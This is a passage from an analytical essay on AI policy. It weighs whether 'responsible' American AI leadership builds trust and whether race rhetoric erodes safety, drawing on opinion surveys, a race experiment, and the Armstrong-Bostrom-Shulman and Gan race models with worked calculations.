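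The survey is a limited test of the 2023 policy. Most of the interviews took place after Trump revoked Order 14110, so they don't measure what people thought of Biden's approach. The answers also depend heavily on how respondents feel about each country in general, and few can have read either country's rules. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view.

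The preference for national rules matters most to the countries that Biden asked to follow American rules. In India, 89% of adults trusted their own government to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Daly and colleagues worried in 2019 about a "might is right" approach, in which a few large powers would set AI ethics for everyone. Section 11 gave some grounds for this worry, because it required the State Department to improve allies' understanding of American policy but did not require it to learn from theirs.

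Countries that depend on American technology also have a practical reason to worry about changes in American policy. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, points out that they rely on foreign companies for chips, data, models and applications, and that the Trump administration has repeatedly reversed itself on trade restrictions. A government that builds its hospitals' software on an American model is exposed to the next reversal. A foreign government that adopted Biden's civil rights provisions in 2023 would also have seen America abandon them 15 months later, although Li and Reich wrote of America's "moral compass" in their article for Stanford HAI.

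Defenders of the 2023 policy can reply that Biden did not try to impose American rules. The White House consulted 20 governments about the companies' commitments, and his executive order directed the Commerce Department to work through international standards bodies, where other countries have a say. Defenders can also argue that small countries will depend on another country's technology, and that the realistic alternative to America is often China. That is a good argument for buying American models, but a country can do so and still model its laws on Europe's.

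### Does regulation slow AI or drive it abroad?

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri argues that the opposite is often true, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He writes that companies themselves report smoother development under well-designed governance.

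Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. These findings count against the idea that regulation usually ruins an industry, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where a rival may be only months behind. Waiting two months for a test result may delay an AI company without prompting an innovation like the better engine a carmaker might invent to meet emissions limits.

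Companies threaten to leave more often than they actually leave. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. An American safety law would be harder to escape, because a developer would have to give up its American customers as well as move its staff and computers.

Regulation can delay products, though. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts. The assistant launched there nine months later, in March 2025. Meta kept developing its models in the meantime, so the objection slowed adoption in Europe much more than it slowed the technology.

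Order 14110 is poor evidence for either side. Its reporting rules required little of companies and did not force any of them to delay a model, so the order could not have seriously harmed American AI or shown that strict rules are harmless.

### Does trust lead people to use AI?

The largest recent study of trust in AI surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey led it with the accounting firm KPMG. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reported that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% of the people surveyed used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, which is at least three in ten regular users.

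So trust is not necessary for adoption. People may use a chatbot because it saves time or because their employer expects it, while doubting what it tells them. Even so, 66% said they relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy. Greater trust might still increase use further, but the study surveyed people only once, so it could not track whether their use changed when their trust did.

The link between safeguards and trust has somewhat better support. In the same study, 70% thought AI needed regulation. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in Portugal that identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important elements in building trust in the government's use of AI. But people who say regulation would make them trust AI may not act accordingly. The review also reports that belief in AI's usefulness predicted adoption better than its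 ease of use did. That comparison leaves out trust, but it suggests that AI may have spread rapidly simply because people find it useful.

Pew found that 62% of Greeks who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Good regulation may have made some Greeks excited, but people who already like AI may also be inclined to think that someone has it under control.

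Defenders of responsible leadership have a stronger argument if they look at voters rather than users. In all 50 American states, more people worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will be too strict, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. People who distrust the industry can use its products every day and still vote to restrict it, as the local votes on data centers in November 2026 suggest. Many of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about safety. But whatever their reasons, voters can keep even a popular company from building the data centers it needs to serve its users.

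### How race rhetoric can weaken safeguards

Critics of responsible leadership object to the word "lead" because a country can lead only if others are behind. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an actual race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. Thilo Hagendorff, one of Daly's co-authors, wrote in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that people who believe they are in a race come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them.

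Talk of a race can do harm even when there is no race. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but this "missile gap" did not exist (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The paper describes the panic over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as a recent parallel, because later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

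Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

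The experiment did not confirm the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher when the opponent had just done so, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than players who were ahead, though the evidence was weaker and depended on what both players had done in the previous round.

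These results only partly support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show that racing made people less careful. Players who acted unsafely also endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. But if people do take more risks when they are behind, that supports the case for responsible leadership, because a country with a comfortable lead would feel less pressure to neglect safety.

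### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

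A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

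*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Two teams with full enmity also choose complete safety if skill matters more (*μ* = 2), because skipping precautions then gains them less.

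Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capabilities, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

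In the model, race rhetoric increases risk by raising enmity. A politician who persuades the public that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe moves *e* toward 1. More surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. This complicates the case for making companies publish what their AI systems can do, though Biden's reporting rule would have informed the government without telling rivals.

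In the version of the model where capabilities are public, a larger lead helps a team act responsibly. The leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Between bitter enemies, where *e* is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a lead of 0.8 chooses 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues did not analyze a team that commits to complete safety in advance, but we can calculate the result from their payoffs. Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor the other's, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1. If one commits to complete safety and the other believes it, the other team wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2 when it chooses safety level *s*. Its payoff, *s*(1 − *s*²/2), is greatest when *s* is about 0.82. It therefore takes more care than before, because it no longer has to match a reckless rival.

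The careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, even though it considers losing as bad as a disaster. In this example, acting responsibly makes a team less likely to lead but still leaves it better off.

The model is far too simple to predict real risks. It has one winner and one decision about safety, and it leaves out governments, customers and teams that learn from each other. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, so it cannot show that safety helps a team win. It is useful because it shows that reasonable teams can end up with a risk none of them wanted.

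Biden's defenders can answer that the solution is to change the teams' incentives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) recommended correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Biden attempted some of this in Order 14110, through its reporting rule and its work on standards. He also promised in section 2(h) to promote safety principles with "our competitors", which is a way to lower enmity, although denying China chips probably raised it.

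### The case for putting the lead first

Supporters of a race accept that it is dangerous but consider losing worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, before authoritarian states do. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. If a safeguard made America lose the race and the winner gained a permanent military advantage, America would also lose any say over later safeguards.

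Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His argument shares Biden's view that the leading country shapes the rules and that America's rules would be better, but it leaves out Biden's claim about trust. Because the evidence for that claim is weak, Bessent's version deserves serious consideration.

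Abiri replies that America would be giving up lasting protections for a lead that soon disappears. He is right about ordinary commercial leads, but his reply does not answer someone who expects a single decisive breakthrough, because a lead of a few months at the right time could then be enough. A better reply is that winning does little good for a country that cannot control what it has built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who could not accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. To justify a risk that high, they would have to be very sure that a rival was about to win and that its victory would be permanent.

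### Who gains from talk of a race?

Companies have often cited competition with China to oppose rules they disliked. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. China has also featured in requests for funding. The New Yorker reports that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money, which one official concluded was a sales pitch.

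Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the race between America and China largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. An article in Transformer supports his view by citing China's national AI strategy, which concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. He co-wrote the research behind that article, so it is not independent support for his view.

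Companies do profit from this story, as critics say, but that does not make it false. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, regardless of the goal stated in Beijing's strategy. Companies also want different policies. Anthropic cites China to argue for chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology widely. Li and Reich warned of a rival power partly to get public money for universities. Reporters who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials found that every conversation came back to China, which suggests that the officials believed what they said, though industry figures had helped shape their thinking.

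A reasonable way to judge a proposed policy is to ask whether it would affect the competition with China. Protecting American models from Chinese spies would, but relaxing the rules on facial recognition in American shops would make little difference.

The Bennett School's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) warns that even sincere talk of an arms race can become self-fulfilling and endanger the values that the competition is supposed to protect, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. In an example reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the opening of Trump's Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

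### Where the two aims coincide and where they conflict

Securing model weights serves both responsibility and leadership, because a theft could end America's lead and let a rival run the model without safeguards. But this works only for closed models. A country that also wants its technology to spread may prefer companies to publish their weights, as Chinese developers do.

Fixing faults that customers would notice also serves both responsibility and leadership. A hospital will not keep buying software that misreads scans, so the developer has a commercial reason to test it. That reason is much weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, such as a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's screening software.

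Delaying a release to make a model safer brings responsibility and leadership into conflict, at least for the company. Suppose a developer finishes a model, finds that it can help criminals break into banks, and needs two months to fix it. A competitor may take the developer's customers in the meantime. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how developers respond to a rival's breakthrough by releasing their own models quickly, often cutting planned safety evaluations short.

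A company that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor, but if that competitor is also American, America's lead is unchanged. If a law makes every American developer spend two extra months on testing, none of them loses customers to another, and only foreign companies gain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that America led China by about seven months on average. With that lead, America's released models would still be about five months ahead after the delay. The delay would not grow with each new model, as long as developers could train the next one while testing the last.

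Slowing the research itself would shrink the American lead more. If American developers advanced at 80% of their rivals' speed, a seven-month lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month and be gone in about three years. Chinese developers might slow down too if they depend on following American discoveries, but nobody knows by how much.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much slowing down might reduce the risk of catastrophe. He modeled three companies during the period between an AI that automates AI engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, companies that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If they keep racing but raise the share of computing they devote to safety from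 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to about 54%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common limit. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but no speed limit, would not slow the race.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so his results depend on that scenario. If it is even roughly right, the common limit would add 51 months, about seven times America's estimated lead over China. The limit reduces risk more than any other safeguard in Gan's model, but America could not adopt it without China's agreement and expect to stay ahead.
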